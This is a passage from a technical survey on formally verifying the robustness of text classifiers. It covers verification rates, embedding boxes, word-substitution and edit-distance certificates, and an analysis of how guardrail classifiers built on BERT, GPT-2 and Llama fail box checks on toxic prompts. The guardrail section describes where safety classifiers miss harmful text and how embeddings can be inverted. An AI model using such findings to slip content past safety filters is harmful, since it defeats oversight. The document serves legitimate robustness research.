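If every vector in a box gets the intended label, so does every vector in a smaller box inside it. Shrinking the boxes therefore keeps every true property true and may make some false ones true, without any change to the classifier. In DeepPrism's tests on film reviews, the verification rate rose from 2% at ε = 0.15 to 28% at ε = 0.09 and 84% at ε = 0.05. If the boxes shrink to single points, each property only requires the classifier to label the original text correctly, and the rate equals ordinary accuracy on those texts.

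These figures also depend on the tool. At ε = 0.07, the older tools RNN-Guard and Prover verified 39% and 48% of the film reviews, and DeepPrism verified 59%. A slower version of DeepPrism, which divides each approximation into 16 parts, verified 88%.

Changing the size of the boxes can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. At ε = 0.012, Bosman and colleagues found rates of 93% for one digit classifier and 100% for another. At ε = 0.04, the rates were 66% for the first and 49% for the second. If they had tested only one ε, their choice of ε would have determined which classifier looked better.

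### Which texts are in the denominator?

If a classifier mislabels a text, that text's embedding is a counterexample in its own box, so the property is false. Many studies remove such texts before verification. This is reasonable for measuring how stable the correct answers are, but it can make an inaccurate classifier look better than it is.

In another invented example, classifier C labels 60 of 100 texts correctly, and a tool proves the property for 54 of those. Classifier D labels 95 correctly, and the tool proves the property for 76 of those. C has the higher rate among correctly labelled texts (90% against 80%), but D has the higher rate among all 100 texts (76% against 54%).

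Papers do not always make the denominator clear. The DeepPrism paper describes selecting 100 images for its image experiments, skipping the misclassified ones and reporting the number of robust images out of 100. The skipped images could still count in the total, or the researchers could have replaced them.

Competition benchmarks may also leave out easy cases on purpose. For VNN-COMP's vision transformers, the proposers removed both images for which an attack found a counterexample and images that a simple verifier could prove. For another set of image classifiers, they removed the easily proved images but kept some with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total. These selections help to compare tools on hard problems, but the resulting rates are weak evidence of how robust the classifiers are on ordinary images. The safeNLP proposers drew their boxes at random from those around the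 positive sentences, so the safeNLP rates at least describe that collection.

Adding inputs because they are easy to verify can also bias the results. For this reason, Bosman and colleagues did not add such images for one image classifier, even though they had few usable results for it.

### Why 90% verified is not a 90% chance of withstanding an attack

Suppose a tool has proved the property for 90 of 100 boxes. An attack that stays inside one of those 90 boxes cannot succeed. The other 10 may contain counterexamples, and an attacker who can choose the text will concentrate on them.

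An attacker can also try more than one text. If 90% of a large collection of texts have verified boxes, an attacker who picks 20 at random has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one without a verified box.

Not every such text is vulnerable. The tool may have timed out on a true property, or the only counterexamples may be vectors that no sentence produces. A new typo can also move a sentence's embedding out of a verified box, where the guarantee no longer applies. The attacker's chance of success could therefore be higher or lower than 10%, depending on what the attacker may change and how many attempts are possible.

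### Three counts and two limits

The simplest improvement is to report how many properties were proved, refuted and left undecided. A "violated" answer without a checked counterexample should count as undecided. It also helps to separate timeouts from "unknown" answers and crashes, because a longer run can help only with timeouts.

These counts give the lower and upper limits directly. If researchers also publish the answer for each property, others can combine the results of several tools. In the invented example, doing so raised the lower limit from 40% to 45%.

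### Curves of problems solved against time

A curve can show how many properties a tool has settled at each point up to the time limit. Suppose two tools have each settled 50 of 100 properties after 20 seconds. The first had already settled 49 after two seconds, so a longer run would probably add little, but the second had settled only 30 after ten seconds, so its curve is still rising and more time would probably help. Proofs and refutations should have separate curves, since counterexamples often turn up early.

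An average running time is less informative because it depends on the time limit. Troxell and colleagues count each timeout as 600 seconds and report that α,β-CROWN averaged 69.5 seconds on the 14 exclusive-pair instances, of which it proved 13. If it timed out on the other one, that run adds 43 seconds to the average, and the 13 proofs averaged about 29 seconds.

The curve also has to be labelled as showing either waiting time or processor time. When Bosman and colleagues ran eight queries in parallel instead of one, the average waiting time per image fell from 9,781 to 4,433 seconds, while the processor time rose from 10,162 to 27,234 seconds.

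### The largest safe ε for each text

For ε-cubes, researchers can avoid choosing a single ε by finding the largest safe one for each text, which Bosman and colleagues call the critical ε. No change to the embedding up to that distance can change the label.

A binary search can approximate the largest safe ε, because a small cube lies inside every larger cube with the same centre. Suppose a tool proves the property at ε = 0.02 and finds a counterexample at ε = 0.04. The largest safe ε lies between these values, so the next test is at 0.03. If that run times out, the tool can try other values, and in the worst case the range stays at 0.02 to 0.04. A timeout therefore makes the search result less precise, whereas in a test at a single ε it would leave the text undecided.

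If εᵢ* is the largest safe ε for text i, then the share of true properties at any chosen ε is

share(ε) = (number of texts with εᵢ* ≥ ε) / (number of texts).

A curve therefore shows the share for every box size, and comparing two classifiers' curves shows where their ranking changes. For one pair of digit classifiers, the curves crossed between ε = 0.06 and ε = 0.08.

Bosman and colleagues tested 12 ordinarily trained digit classifiers at 200 values of ε, with a one-hour limit per query. Only 61 of 2,301 searches (2.6%) had a timeout or other error between the largest ε proved and the smallest ε refuted. For 11 of the 12 networks, the results were compatible with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Most of the adversarially trained networks did not fit this pattern, so assuming it for a text classifier would be risky.

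The researchers also found no significant difference between training and test images, even for adversarially trained networks. This is mildly reassuring for text studies that verify only boxes around training sentences. However, the researchers used only about 100 images from each set, which may be too few to reveal a small difference.

The method works less well when verification is hard. For one adversarially trained photograph classifier, the verifier could not resolve any query for 62% of the test images. For a convolutional digit classifier, every search had a timeout or error near the boundary, and the average gap between the proved and refuted values was 0.036. The heads in text studies are much smaller, so their gaps should usually be narrower.

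A semantic box has no single ε, but one can similarly shrink or stretch the box around the original sentence by a factor λ and search for the largest safe λ. If this value is 1 or more, the property holds for the original box. If it is just below 1, the box nearly passed, whereas a much smaller value means that the property failed close to the sentence. Both count equally as failures in a verification rate.

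### What a result table should state

A reader needs the following information to interpret a verification rate:

- how the researchers drew the boxes, with the number of coordinates and either ε or the typical side lengths;
- how they chose the texts, including whether they used training or unseen texts and whether they removed any because they were easy or hard to verify;
- whether misclassified texts are in the denominator;
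- the number of properties proved, refuted with a checked counterexample, and left undecided by timeouts, "unknown" answers or errors;
- the lower and upper limits on the share of true properties;
- the verifier, its version and settings, and whether it is sound and complete in that configuration;
- the time limit per property, whether it refers to waiting time or processor time, and the hardware, memory and number of parallel runs;
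- the classifier's ordinary accuracy and its rate of false alarms;
- for a comparison of classifiers, whether all of them faced the same texts and boxes.

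## Does a verified region contain real sentences?

In 2022, Casadio and colleagues could prove robustness only for ε-cubes with ε no larger than 0.001, while the closest sentences in their data were about 0.05 apart. The corners of the largest such cube are 0.001 × √384, or about 0.02, from its centre, so the cube cannot reach another sentence in the data. Each proof covered infinitely many vectors but perhaps only one sentence, and running the classifier once would have been enough to find that sentence's label. The researchers left open whether it is possible to check that a given region contains meaningful sentences. Later work estimates this by sampling.

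### Empty vectors and misplaced sentences

The embedding gap is that most vectors in a box are not the embedding of any sentence, and some sentences whose embeddings fall in the box may not have the intended meaning.

An encoder reads a limited number of word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so it can produce only finitely many embeddings. A box contains infinitely many vectors, so nearly all of them match no text. A proof that every vector in the box gets the intended label still covers every sentence whose embedding lies in the box. But the vectors that match no text make the property harder to prove, and they make a failure hard to interpret, because the counterexample may be a vector that the classifier head never receives as input.

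A proof can be correct even when the verified region contains sentences that don't belong in it. Casadio and colleagues give an example in which Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which leaves out the question of whether the chatbot is human. If the encoder puts both versions in a verified box, the head is guaranteed to classify the second as a question about the chatbot's identity.

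Other kinds of data have the same problem. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes it for any program that turns objects into vectors, runs a network on them and turns the output back into objects. Users care about the objects, so their specification has to include both conversions. Text is a hard case because the first conversion is a large neural network.

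### How many variants fall inside the boxes?

Casadio and colleagues measure how many sentences a set of boxes contains and call the result generalisability. If V is the set of embeddings of some test sentences with the intended meaning, and B₁, …, B_l are the boxes, then

generalisability = |V ∩ (B₁ ∪ … ∪ B_l)| / |V|,

where the bars count the vectors in a set. To obtain V, the researchers altered the positive sentences with typing errors and word edits, and for the medical queries also with Polyjuice. This gave 144,500 robot variants and 11,209 medical ones. The table sets generalisability beside ERAN's verification rates for heads with ordinary training.

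| Boxes | Robot variants inside | Robot boxes proved | Medical variants inside | Medical boxes proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-cubes, ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| ε-cubes, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 0% | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| Word-level (robot) or Polyjuice (medical) | 47.67% | 1.80% | 28.74% | 50.09% |
| Whole class, shrunk | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% | 0% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no variants, with 10 across the 989 medical cubes. Larger boxes contain many more variants but rarely pass verification. Casadio and colleagues call this the verifiability-generalisability trade-off. Semantic boxes reduce it, most clearly for the medical queries. The Polyjuice boxes contain about as many variants as the larger cubes but pass far more often.

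The word-level boxes together fill only about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of a box around all the training sentences, yet they contain nearly half of the variants, which the researchers find encouraging. However, a variant with one changed letter or word usually stays close to its original, so any box of suitable size around the original will contain many such variants. The larger ε-cubes, which use no information about language, contained 38.47%. The word-level boxes also had an advantage in this test, since six of the eleven kinds of edit in the robot variants are the kinds these boxes enclose.

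These percentages include variants in boxes that ERAN did not prove, which is why the class box comes first even though no proof applies to it. A user needs to know what percentage of variants lie in proved boxes. If the proved boxes contain a proportional share of the variants, that figure is about 0.9% (1.80% of 47.67%) for the word-level robot boxes and about 14% for the Polyjuice boxes.

In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only the variants in proved boxes. They used the Marabou verifier with the smallest encoder and the boxes built from up to 16 mixed variants per sentence.

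| Data and head | Boxes proved | Variants in proved boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, ordinary training | 2.56% | 2.85% |
| Robot, trained in the boxes | 15.92% | 19.00% |
| Robot, trained, doubtful variants removed | 21.89% | 21.65% |
| Medical, ordinary training | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| Medical, trained in the boxes | 70.61% | 70.05% |
| Medical, trained, doubtful variants removed | 73.47% | 70.60% |

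The two columns are suspiciously similar, as they would be if the researchers had counted the same variants they used to build the boxes. Each box contains its own variants by construction, so proving 70% of the boxes covers about 70% of the variants. The paper also uses the same symbol for both sets. The last row fits this explanation too, because the filter kept 96.2% of the medical variants, and 96.2% of 73.47% is 70.7%, almost exactly the reported figure. The second column is therefore probably weak evidence about unseen sentences. A better test would use questions that people wrote independently, such as the held-out test questions.

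### Sentences of the other class

To measure misplaced sentences, Casadio and colleagues define the embedding error. Here V is the set of embeddings of sentences that do not have the intended label, and

embedding error = (number of boxes that contain at least one vector of V) / l.

They altered the negative sentences in the same way as the positive ones and checked whether any of the resulting variants fell inside the verified boxes. None of the 12,709 variants of the medical queries did. In the worst case for the robot questions, 3 of the 3,400 boxes (0.09%) contained negative variants, 101 of the 40,270 in total. One of these was "You a chump", from "Are you a chump?" Some cases reflect questionable labels. For example, the negative training data include "are robot you you a", which looks like a scrambled positive question.

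Casadio and colleagues conclude that embedding errors do not seem severe in practice, but their measurement understates them in several ways. One is that the percentages divide by all 3,400 boxes, while the counts must cover only the verified ones. The counts change with the head, even though the boxes stay the same. The highest count was 3, out of about 744 boxes that Marabou verified, or 0.4%. For the head with ordinary training, the count was 1 out of about 87, or 1.1%.

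Counting only verified boxes also hides errors. If a box contains a negative sentence that the head labels correctly, that sentence is a counterexample and the box fails verification. A box with misplaced sentences therefore stays in the count only if the head mislabels all of them. An accurate head will produce a low embedding error even if many boxes contain misplaced sentences.

The measure also assumes that every variant of a positive sentence is still positive. If a rewrite turns a question about the chatbot into something else, the box encloses it and the measure does not count it as an error.

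### Do the variants keep their meaning?

Casadio and colleagues asked two people to rate 290 pairs of original and altered sentences for similarity of meaning, grammar and whether the positive label was still correct. The table shows the results for the label. The remaining answers were "unsure".

| Variants | Label correct, rater 1 | Label correct, rater 2 | Label wrong, rater 1 | Label wrong, rater 2 |
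|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, typing errors and word edits | 88% | 85% | 1% | 5% |
| Robot, Vicuna rewrites | 78% | 70% | 20% | 24% |
| Medical, typing errors and word edits | 90% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Medical, Vicuna rewrites | 88% | 74% | 4% | 0% |

A rewrite can stay close in meaning to the original sentence but no longer fit its label. In one pair, Vicuna changed "does that make you" to "does that make it", which turned a question about the chatbot into one about computers in general. Both raters gave the pair a high score for similarity but rejected the label.

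These error rates matter because a box has to enclose every variant. The mixed robot boxes contain four or five Vicuna rewrites each. If 20% to 24% of rewrites lose the label independently, roughly 60% to 75% of the boxes contain at least one that should be negative. A head that labels this rewrite correctly cannot pass verification on that box, so some of the failures on robot boxes may be correct behaviour. The estimate is rough, since the raters saw only 50 robot rewrites and often disagreed about which ones had lost the label. Their agreement on labels was 0.29, where 1 is perfect.

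The researchers also tried two automatic checks. One is the filter described earlier, which requires a cosine similarity above 0.6. With the smallest encoder, it kept 67% of the Vicuna rewrites of positive robot questions and 99% of the word-level edits. The researchers do not report whether the rewrites it removed are the ones people would reject. The check is also circular because the similarities come from the same encoder used to build the boxes. If the encoder wrongly places a sentence near the original, the sentence passes.

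*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested whether embeddings reveal if a simple statement is part of a longer sentence's content. Cosine similarity settled between 0.68 and 0.71 whether or not the statement was part of the content, so a threshold of 0.6 would generally have accepted both. Correcting for the overall spread of the embeddings made similarity informative enough for a first screening, but not for a final decision.

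The other check, ROUGE, measures overlap in wording. Its precision is the share of words or word sequences in the rewrite that also appear in the original, and its recall is the share of those in the original that also appear in the rewrite. Overlap is a poor guide to meaning. "No pain when straightening knee" reverses the meaning of "pain when straightening knee" but has a single-word precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1. Vicuna's rewrite of "What are your chances of dying in your sleep?" as "How likely is it that you will pass away while sleeping?" shares no words with the original, so it scores zero. Casadio and colleagues therefore do not treat a low score as proof of a bad rewrite.

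### Can a sample support a guarantee?

Generalisability and embedding error are frequencies in a sample, so they cannot turn a proof about vectors into a proof about sentences. Such a proof would need the statement

for every text s in the intended set, E(s) lies in a verified box.

For a finite list of texts, anyone can run the encoder to check whether the embeddings fall inside the verified region, but running the whole classifier on the same list would give the labels directly. For a set too large to list, showing that every embedding falls inside the region requires a proof about the encoder.

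A sample can at best support a statistical claim. If 12,709 independent negative variants produce no embedding error, the true error rate among such variants is below about 0.024% with 95% confidence. But the medical variants come from only about 1,050 sentences, and variants of one sentence tend to succeed or fail together. Treating each original sentence as one observation raises the upper limit to about 0.3%. Even that limit applies only to sentences produced the same way as the sample, and an attacker will look for different ones.

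The proof guarantees which label the classifier gives any sentence inside a verified box, but the share of future sentences that will fall inside remains as uncertain as any test result.

### Boxes around toxic prompts

Kezins and colleagues built their three guardrail classifiers, which filter harmful content, on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew the boxes around 10,000 toxic examples from ToxiGen, a data set of machine-generated hate speech. Each example's vector is the model's last hidden state at the position that summarises the whole text.

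As explained earlier, checking one corner of the box is enough for such a head. If the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ in coordinate i, and the head has weights wᵢ and bias b, the weighted sum at that corner is

z_min = b + Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).

The property holds exactly when σ(z_min) is above the decision threshold, where σ is the increasing function that turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

Kezins and colleagues argue that attacking a classifier by hand can only rule out the attacks that someone tries, whereas their check covers a whole region, takes almost no time and requires no change to the classifier. A positive result would be a strong guarantee about the head, but the check found a counterexample in every configuration. The researchers reject the explanation that the boxes are simply too large, because some of the toxic examples themselves score far below both decision thresholds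 they tried.

| Classifier | Best-balance threshold | Cautious threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 |

These failures are real texts, including a string of sexist generalisations followed by an irrelevant answer about local news, but ordinary testing found them. A single box around all 10,000 examples includes the low-scoring ones, so it had to fail, and calculating the worst corner added nothing to that conclusion. With several boxes, failure is less certain because the clustering can leave examples out. The study gives one result per configuration and does not report how many of the separate boxes passed.

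The researchers also tested how well the boxes represent toxicity. They built boxes from 9,900 examples and tested them on a further 100 toxic and 100 benign ones. They define a box's recall as the share of new toxic examples inside it, and its precision as the share of benign examples outside it, which is usually called specificity. The single GPT-2 box had 83% recall and 56% precision, and the Llama box had 23% recall and 89% precision. Splitting the Llama box into clusters raised recall to at most 28% and lowered precision to about 64%.

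By this definition, 44 of the 100 benign examples lay inside the GPT-2 box. At the best-balance threshold, the GPT-2 classifier wrongly flagged about 25 benign examples. If both tests used the same 100 examples, at least 19 benign examples were inside the box and correctly scored as harmless. Each of these correct scores counts as a counterexample to the property.

Kezins and colleagues attribute the low recall of the Llama box to toxic examples being widely scattered in the larger model, but much of the low recall may come from the number of coordinates. In any one coordinate, a new example has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. If the coordinates were independent, a new example would fall inside every range 86% of the time with 768 coordinates, as in the base versions of BERT and GPT-2, and 44% of the time with Llama's 4,096.

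### How far away is the worst corner?

A simple model shows how demanding the box test is. Suppose the head gives the same weight w to 768 independent coordinates, each spread evenly between −a and a. A single coordinate has a standard deviation of a/√3, so the score before σ has a standard deviation of

wa × √(768/3) = 16wa.

At the worst corner, every coordinate equals −a and the score is 768wa below its mean. That is 768/16 = √(3 × 768) = 48 standard deviations.

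Fewer than one in ten million vectors from this distribution would score 10 or more standard deviations below the mean. A head with its threshold there would almost never miss a toxic example, but it would fail the box test, which requires a gap of more than 48 standard deviations between the mean and the threshold.

The distance from the mean to the worst corner of the box grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. If the coordinates are evenly spread, it is 9.5 standard deviations for 30 coordinates and 111 for 4,096. It is larger for bell-shaped coordinates, because 10,000 examples then extend about 3.85 standard deviations in each direction. The worst corner of a 768-coordinate box is then about 107 standard deviations from the mean. The distance is smaller if the head relies on only a few coordinates, and falls to 1.7 standard deviations for a single evenly spread one.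 Real hidden states are not independent, so these figures do not apply directly to the three classifiers.

These results show that failing the box test is weak evidence of the quality of a classifier of this kind. Although the test gave both classifiers the same result, at the best-balance threshold the Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic test examples with 3 false alarms, while GPT-2 caught 85 with about 25.

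### Why a counterexample has no text

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in models such as GPT-2 and Llama, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) confirms that the theorem's conditions hold for GPT-2. So Kezins and colleagues make too strong a claim about vectors from real texts when they write that turning a counterexample back into a prompt is fundamentally impossible because the vector is a compressed summary of the whole text. The theorem does not cover BERT, which has a different design.

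In principle, then, the last vector identifies its prompt. But the recovery method of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the hidden states at every position. It tries each possible next token until the state matches. They leave an efficient method that uses only the last vector to future work.

Sentence embeddings are already partly reversible. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained a model to guess a text from its embedding, embed the guess, compare the two embeddings and revise the guess up to five times. On texts of 60 to 80 characters embedded with an OpenAI model, this method exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces.

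The corner of a box, by contrast, was not computed from any text. Under the theorem, each prompt has its own vector, but some vectors may have no prompt. One could still search for a text whose vector lies close to the corner. If that text is toxic and scores below the threshold, it is a real failure. If the nearest text lies far away, the counterexample has no practical meaning. Whether any text lies nearby is also an open question for the 648 counterexamples in the safeNLP benchmark, and it is harder to answer there because each consists of only 30 numbers.

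### A probability instead of a box

Kezins and colleagues also propose a method that gives less weight to remote corners. They describe the toxic examples with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, and calculate how much of it the classifier scores above the threshold. If component c has weight π_c, and the score before σ has mean m_c and standard deviation s_c within it, the result is

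P = Σ_c π_c × [1 − Φ((t − m_c)/s_c)],

where t is the threshold on the scale before σ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Classifier | Toxic test examples caught, best-balance threshold | Mixture, best-balance threshold | Mixture, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% |

The researchers call these figures probabilistic certificates and interpret BERT's 55% as a gap in its safety. The formula is exact for the fitted mixture, but the mixture may not describe real toxic prompts well. For Llama, the mixture predicts that 20% of toxic prompts score below 0.80. A random sample of 100 would almost certainly include some of these, but the lowest test score was 0.80. Either the mixture fits badly or the 100 test examples differ from the 10,000. The share of the 10,000 examples that each classifier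 caught would help to settle this, but the paper reports only the lowest scores.

BERT's mixture has a single component, so a result of 55% means that the mean score is 0.13 standard deviations above the threshold. Its toxic examples cluster around a score of 0.5, close to the threshold of 0.48, and lowering the threshold to 0.13 puts almost all of them above it. The reported 100% is rounded, so up to 50 of 10,000 examples could still score below 0.13, and at least one does, with a score of 0.070.

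## When does a verified region give a guarantee about words?

A proof about a box in embedding space applies to a set of texts if their embeddings are certain to lie inside the box. This is hard to show for a sentence encoder, but easy for a classifier that looks up one vector per word in a fixed table. Researchers list the words allowed at each position of a text, enclose their vectors in a box, and verify the entire network above the table. If the proof succeeds, the classifier gives every text built from the lists the same label as the original.

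### One box for each word

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, build a box for each position in the same way as a semantic box, but from the vectors of the original word and its listed substitutes. Together, these boxes form one larger box, which the verifier checks. The computation needed to build it grows with the number of listed words, while the number of texts inside is the product of the lists' lengths.

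Suppose a film-review classifier reads "great acting throughout", and each of the three positions has a list of four possible words. These 12 words produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 texts, such as "superb cast overall". Each word has a vector (u, v).

| Options and their vectors | Range of u | Range of v | Lowest u − v of a word | Lowest u − v in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great (0.4, 0.1), superb (0.6, 0.3), fine (0.3, 0.1), excellent (0.5, 0.3) | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
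| acting (0.2, 0.2), performances (0.4, 0.3), cast (0.1, 0.1), playing (0.3, 0.4) | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| throughout (0.1, 0.2), overall (0.2, 0.2), everywhere (0.3, 0.4), consistently (0.4, 0.4) | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Let the margin for the positive label be a constant c plus the sum of u − v over the three words. With c = 0.7, the lowest margin in the box is 0.7 + 0 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.1. This one calculation proves that the classifier labels all 64 texts positive.

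With c = 0.3, the lowest margin in the box is −0.3, so the property is false. But the lowest margin among the 64 texts is 0.3 (for example, "fine playing everywhere" has 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3), so the classifier labels all 64 correctly. The counterexample combines the lowest u with the highest v at each position. At the first position this gives (0.3, 0.3), and no listed word has that vector.

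With 64 texts, you can run the classifier on every one, but real texts have far too many variants for this. Jia and colleagues allow up to eight substitutes per word, chosen using word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart, and use a language model to reject substitutes that make the text much less likely. With these rules, the median film review in their data has 10³¹ variants. Checking them all at a billion texts per second would take about 300 trillion years.

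Jia and colleagues add a trainable layer that transforms each word's vector before they draw the box. Training encourages this layer to arrange the substitutes so that the box around them contains little empty space.

### Interval bounds and exhaustive checks

The first proofs of this kind used interval bound propagation, which applies the interval arithmetic from the section on MaxSens in both training and the final proof. Jia and colleagues added the worst-case loss over the box to the ordinary training loss. They started with boxes shrunk to the original words and widened them gradually. The resulting film-review classifiers labelled 75% of reviews correctly when an attacker chose the substitutes, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after training on added variants. These figures are upper limits on the share of reviews that are robust, because an attack can miss harmful combinations.

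In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) could measure that share exactly because they allowed only a few changes per text and checked every variant. A box is too large for this setting because it includes texts in which every word has changed. They replaced it with a simplex, the region spanned by the original text and its variants with one change. The example has nine such variants, so the simplex has 10 corners. To allow up to δ changes, they moved each variant's corner δ times as far from the original. The enlarged simplex still has 10 corners, and it contains every text with up to δ changes. When δ = 2, for example, a text with two changes lies halfway between two corners.

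In the example with c = 0.3, the original text has a margin of 0.5, and no single substitution lowers it by more than 0.1. The simplex for three changes allows three times that drop, so its lowest margin is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. This proves the label for all 64 texts, which the box could not do.

The table gives the results for film reviews with up to three typing errors, each replacing a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard.

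| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct for every variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Added variants | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| On attacks | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The classifier trained on attacks looks robust when tested with an attack, but checking every variant reveals errors that the attack missed. For example, the attack failed on "you've seen them a million times", but changing "seen" to "sern" reversed the label. With synonyms in place of typing errors, training on attacks came much closer to training with interval bounds, at 74.6% against 76.5%. The synonym lists are much smaller, so there are fewer variants for an attack to miss.

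Exhaustive checking took up to 5,136 runs per sentence for three synonyms and up to 1,436,026 for three typing errors. The interval method needs the equivalent of about two runs, plus a pass through the first layer for each corner of the simplex. It verified nearly as many sentences as the exhaustive check for the classifier trained with interval bounds, but its bounds were very loose for the other classifiers.

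Both teams used shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for interval bounds on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth.

### The maximal safe radius

Another approach measures a text's maximal safe radius, which *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines as the distance from the text's embedding to the nearest vector with another label. The user chooses which words may change, and the vectors of the others stay fixed. For cubes, the maximal safe radius is the largest safe ε from the section on timeouts.

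Calculating the safe radius exactly is NP-hard, but it can be bounded from below and above. For the lower bound, linear bounds on the network, similar to those in α,β-CROWN, give a radius that is certainly safe. For the upper bound, a Monte Carlo tree search like DLV's tries real replacement words. If one changes the label, the safe radius cannot exceed that replacement's distance from the original.

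This gives three cases for a proposed substitute:

- Inside the lower limit, the substitute certainly keeps the label.
- Between the limits, the label may or may not change.
- Beyond the upper limit, the substitute may still keep the label, because the limit comes from a different word in a different direction.

The table shows average limits for single-word changes, as fractions of the largest distance in the embedding space. All four classifiers use 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, a standard set of word embeddings.

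| Texts | Lower limit | Upper limit | Words with a label-changing substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 0.018 | 0.951 | 5.1% |
| Short film reviews | 0.007 | 0.646 | 37.4% |
| AG News | 0.005 | 0.898 | 10.8% |
| NEWS | 0.001 | 0.679 | 34.0% |

Most of the large gap between the upper and lower limits comes from how La Malfa and colleagues count failed searches. When the search finds no harmful substitute for a word, they set that word's upper limit to 1. Without those words, the average distance to a harmful substitute is only about 0.05. For the short reviews, that is still more than seven times the average lower limit.

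A lower limit of 0.007 may be too small to include any other word, in which case the proof covers only the original text. The limits are larger for embeddings with fewer coordinates. For vectors trained along with the classifier, the average lower limit on the short reviews was 0.278 with five coordinates and 0.002 with 100. For a few words in the long reviews, the lower limit exceeded the diameter of the whole space, which proves that any word in the vocabulary could replace them without changing the classification.

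Distance is also an imperfect guide to meaning. La Malfa and colleagues point out that "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so their GloVe vectors can be close together. A radius large enough to include useful synonyms may include antonyms too. *TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) instead uses the number of substituted words as the radius.

### Matching a radius to a list in transformers

Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, connect the radius to an explicit list of words. They first train the table of word vectors to place related words close together, then freeze it and train a transformer on those vectors. For each sentence, a binary search finds the largest ε for which their verifier can prove that the label stays the same when every word's vector moves by up to ε in each coordinate. They then measure δ, the largest difference in any coordinate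 between a word's vector and those of its listed substitutes. If δ ≤ ε, the proof covers every combination of substitutes.

They tested 50 sentences per model.

| Task | Transformer blocks | Test accuracy | Sentences certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income, with gender terms exchanged | 8 | 88% | 90% |
| Predicting income, with gender terms exchanged | 10 | 88% | 12% |
| Detecting toxic comments, with toxic terms exchanged | 3 | 95% | 50% |

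The verifier is sound but incomplete, so the drop from 90% to 12% could mean that the deeper model treats gender terms differently or that the bounds became looser. The researchers left out BERT because they considered it intractable to verify.

The high rate for eight blocks depends on how the word table was trained. The gender terms differ by at most 0.0003 in any coordinate, so the model receives almost the same vector for "male" and "female". The researchers want this for fairness, but a classifier that needs to distinguish related words would lose information.

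The trained table also determines which substitutes count, because the lists contain the 50 nearest neighbours of certain words in that table. For toxic terms, these neighbours include fragments of words. Chen and colleagues suggest that a certificate would protect against disguised spellings of insults, but it does so only for spellings on the list. An unfamiliar spelling usually splits into several word pieces, which changes the length of the input and takes it outside the verified region.

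### Inserting and deleting characters

A box has a fixed number of coordinates, so it cannot contain texts of different lengths. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, therefore bound how much a single edit can change the margin. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. If each edit changes the margin by at most G, the label is safe for

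k = ⌊margin / G⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a margin of 2.7 and G = 1, any two edits are safe.

Their method, LipsLev, calculates G layer by layer for a convolutional network, which reads a text through a sliding window of characters. Replacing a character moves its vector by at most the largest distance between two character vectors. Inserting or deleting a character adds or removes a vector of limited length. Each later layer can enlarge the change by a factor that depends on its weights, and G is the product of these factors. The network adds up its results over all positions, so shifting the rest of the text does not by itself change the output.

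The table compares LipsLev with an exhaustive check of every single edit. The news classifier has one convolutional layer with 150,000 weights.

| Texts | Ordinary accuracy | One edit, exhaustive check | One edit, LipsLev | Two edits, LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Short film reviews | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Long film reviews | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
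| Fake-news articles (50 only) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

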